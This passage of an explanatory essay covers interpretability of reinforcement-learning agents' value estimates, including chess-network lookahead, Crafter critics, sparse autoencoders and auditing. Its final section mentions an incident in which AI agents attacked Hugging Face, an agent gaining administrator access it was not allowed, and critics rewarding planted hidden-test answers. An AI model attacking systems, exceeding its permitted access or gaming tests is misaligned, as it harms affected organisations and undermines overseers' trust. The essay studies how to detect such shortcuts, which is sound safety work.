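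Sandmann and colleagues read off the network's top-ranked move after each layer, leaving out the later layers. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They call these *forgotten puzzles* and collected 8,648 of them, alongside 23,601 that the network solved.

The network had looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles too. One part of it passes information from the square where the player's second move will land (the third move of the sequence, counting the opponent's reply) to the square where the first will land. In 61.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, cutting the connection between these two squares affected the correct move more than cutting the other 4,095 connections in that part. A simple program trained on the network's activations could also predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved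 puzzles.

None of this would appear in a list of contributions by piece, because the squares that matter may still be empty and so have no piece to remove.

The last layers overrode the plan because they favoured safe moves. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

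In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. But its estimate for the position before the move could be badly wrong, as in these two puzzles.

| Estimated chance of winning | Rook sacrifice | Queen sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| After the correct move | 97.9% | 99.3% |
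| After the move the network preferred | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The low estimates are wrong even though the network itself misses the sacrifice. The value output learns to predict games in which a search program, guided by the network, chooses the moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the correct move 99.4 per cent of the time. However, two puzzles don't show how common such errors are.

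For the rook sacrifice, a perfect division of the 4.5 per cent among the pieces would explain an estimate that does not account for the winning move. A reader might learn that the rook is valuable, but not that it is valuable because sacrificing it wins.

A fairly simple check for this is to compare the value estimate for a position with the highest estimate after any legal move. The two should be close if the estimates are consistent. The rook puzzle has 23 legal moves, so the check takes 24 runs of the network, and it would reveal a gap of 93.4 percentage points. The researcher could then calculate the contributions after the winning move and see how they differ from those before it. This check covers only one move, and finding a longer plan inside the network takes experiments like those of Sandmann and colleagues.

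The same limit applies to Naderi and colleagues' conclusion that their Crafter critic contains an implicit *world model*, meaning that it has learned enough about how the game works to predict what will follow. Their tests compare the values of separate states, so a critic could pass them by learning which combinations of tools and materials usually come before a reward, without representing the steps in between.

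### Velocity, time and memory

In Pong, a ball in the middle of the screen is good for the agent if it is flying towards the opponent's unguarded corner, and bad if it is flying towards the agent's own. Removing the ball removes both its position and its velocity, and leaves a game with no ball. Reversing only the velocity is more informative. This means changing the sign of two numbers if the agent receives a list of objects, but if it receives four frames, the researcher has to redraw the ball in the earlier ones.

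The time left in a game can matter even when nothing on the screen shows it. In Tag, the player and the target can each move at most half a unit per step, and a catch requires a distance of one unit or less. If they are ten units apart with five steps left, the player can't catch the target before the game ends, so the target should contribute nothing. But the agent's input contains no clock, so the critic can't take the deadline into account, and a list of the objects' contributions won't show that the time is missing. Adding a clock to the input would let the critic account for the deadline and let a researcher measure its effect by changing the time while leaving the objects alone.

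The order of an object list can also carry information. When Derstroff and colleagues shuffled the list without changing the objects, the simpler network lost between 85 and 93 per cent of its performance. If a researcher deletes a ghost from such a list, the later entries each move up one place, and the estimate may change because of the new order instead of the missing ghost. Leaving the entry blank is safer, but if positions are relative to the player, a row of zeros may look like an object on top of the player. The blank has to match the values used for absent objects in training.

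Memory is harder to handle because an event from earlier in the episode may no longer be visible. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that has to put nine objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket each shape goes into, and every shape's bucket differs between the two rules. The agent sees only whether the game accepts each move, and it remembers up to eight earlier rounds.

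Suppose each rejected move carries a penalty of 1. Before its first move, the agent has an even chance of guessing the wrong rule, so its expected future penalty is 0.5. If the game rejects the move, the object stays where it was and the agent infers the rule from the rejection. The board is the same, but the expected future penalty has fallen to 0. The memory of the rejection therefore contributes +0.5 to the value estimate, and a list of the nine objects can't include that memory.

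Tan and colleagues' agent receives its history as a series of symbols, so a researcher could delete the whole first round and measure its contribution. Changing only "rejected" to "accepted" would create a contradiction, because an accepted object leaves the board. An agent that compresses its past into a hidden memory has no separate entry to delete, so the researcher would have to replay the episode with the event changed, and the agent might act differently from that point on.

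A single value estimate also leaves out risk. Suppose a ghost gives the agent an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 10. Its average effect is 0, the same as a ghost locked in a distant part of the maze. Naderi and colleagues suggest replacing the single number with a vector. Some agents, such as C51, already learn a distribution of possible returns, so a researcher could compare the distributions with and without the ghost.

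### Who chooses the objects?

The researcher supplies the list of objects, and the network may divide the screen differently. For example, a network might recognise ghosts only by their eyes. Removing a whole ghost would still give the correct contribution of −3, but it wouldn't show that the body makes no difference. That would matter after Ms. Pac-Man eats a ghost, because only its harmless eyes travel back to the centre of the maze, and the network might treat them as a dangerous ghost. A researcher can test this by removing the eyes and the body separately, but only if they already suspect it.

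The network's internal units needn't correspond to objects either. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents whose image-processing layers kept their random starting weights, so only the later layers learned. In a version of Pong without randomness, all the information the agent needed passed through one to three of the 64 units in the first of these later layers. Removing those units reduced play to a random level. Pong's ball has a horizontal and a vertical position, and each of the two paddles has a vertical position, so three units are too few for each coordinate to have its own. When the image-processing layers could learn too, 55 to 64 units were active, even though the objects in the game were the same.

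Automatic object discovery replaces the hand-made list with one that a program learns from pictures, like the slots in Nishimoto and Matsubara's agent. This saves work and may find objects a researcher would forget. However, the critic may not use the same divisions, and mistakes in the list carry over into the contributions. Derstroff and colleagues avoided these mistakes by reading positions from the game's memory, and left the effect of imperfect detection to later research.

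A *sparse autoencoder* starts from the network's activations instead of the picture. It is a second network that describes each set of activations $h$ with a list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct $h$ from that list. Tan and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

$$\lVert \hat h - h \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert \hat \ell - \ell \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large feature values, which keeps most features at zero. The third is the error in predicting $\ell$, the scores the agent gave to its possible moves.

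Some of the features combined an object with an action and a stage of the game. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. This fits a strategy of testing whether one rule holds. A list of objects would include the circle but leave out the action and the stage of the game. But the third term in the formula encourages features that predict the agent's moves, so it isn't surprising that some of them describe moves.

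Tan and colleagues also checked how well the features matched concepts they had chosen themselves. For each shape and bucket, they selected features that were right at least 80 per cent of the time when active.

| Concept | Decisions with the concept in which a selected feature was active | Decisions with an active selected feature in which the concept was present |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the chosen object | 78.5% | 72.2% |
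| Chosen bucket | 100% | 51.3% |

The bucket features never missed, but nearly half of their combined signals were false, because different features gave false signals in different situations. The agent was very small and had only two rules to tell apart. Tan and colleagues also analysed the activations that the agent uses to choose moves, not its value estimates.

A researcher could combine such features with the method from the 2020 CoinRun study, which divided the value estimate among activations in a hidden layer. This would give a signed contribution for each feature that the network uses, including features that don't match any object. The researcher would still have to work out what each feature means and test that interpretation by editing the game.

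### Could the method audit other agents?

Naderi and colleagues think their approach could be useful for safety. They mention the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argue that a "more consequential agent" might also rely too heavily on a rule of thumb, as their critic does with its inventory. They write that changing parts of the input could "identify potentially unsafe internal shortcuts before they consistently influence behavior."

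The evidence for explanations by object comes from a game that suits the method unusually well. The table compares this game with the work of an agent that uses a computer to read text, edit files and run programs.

| What the Crafter tests relied on | The computer agent |
|---|---|
| Each item has its own entry in the input | The same fact may appear in several files, messages and logs |
| A missing item has a reasonable replacement | An instruction or an email has no obvious neutral version |
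| The rules determine which state should be worth more | Most tasks have no complete rules, and experts may disagree |
| The researchers have the critic | The agent may have no critic, or its developer may not share it |
| The agent has no memory | Hours of earlier work may affect the next action |

The most basic problem is that some methods for training language models, such as GRPO, don't use a critic. Where a critic exists, it may be a poor guide to what the agent will do, as in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments.

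Explanations by object also leave out the rules about what the agent is allowed to do, and this omission is almost as serious. Suppose a critic's estimate rises when the agent finds an administrator's password. That may be reasonable if the task is to repair the system, but it is a warning sign if the agent is supposed to work without special access. The measurement is the same in both cases, so a reader needs a clear account of the rules to tell them apart.

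An auditor also has to know what to change. In Crafter, Naderi and colleagues looked at the inventory because the value estimates were falling. The Crafter agent's whole input is only 1,345 numbers, but an agent that uses a computer might read thousands of pages during one task.

A narrower audit seems more realistic. A developer who has the critic could put a file with the answers to a hidden test into some copies of a task and an irrelevant file of the same length into the others. If the estimate is consistently higher with the answers, the critic has learned to predict more reward when they are present. This works because the developer chose what the file contains and can remove it without changing anything else. The audit would find only the shortcuts that the developer thought of.

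*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for features associated with success or failure in robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. Its method needs neither a critic nor a list of removable objects. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the models' internal activations from 500 task attempts. The autoencoder has 2,048 features and keeps only the 64 most active at a time. A feature associated with failure could detect the cause, such as a badly placed grip, or just a kind of scene in which failures are common. To tell these apart, a researcher would again have to change only one thing in the scene.
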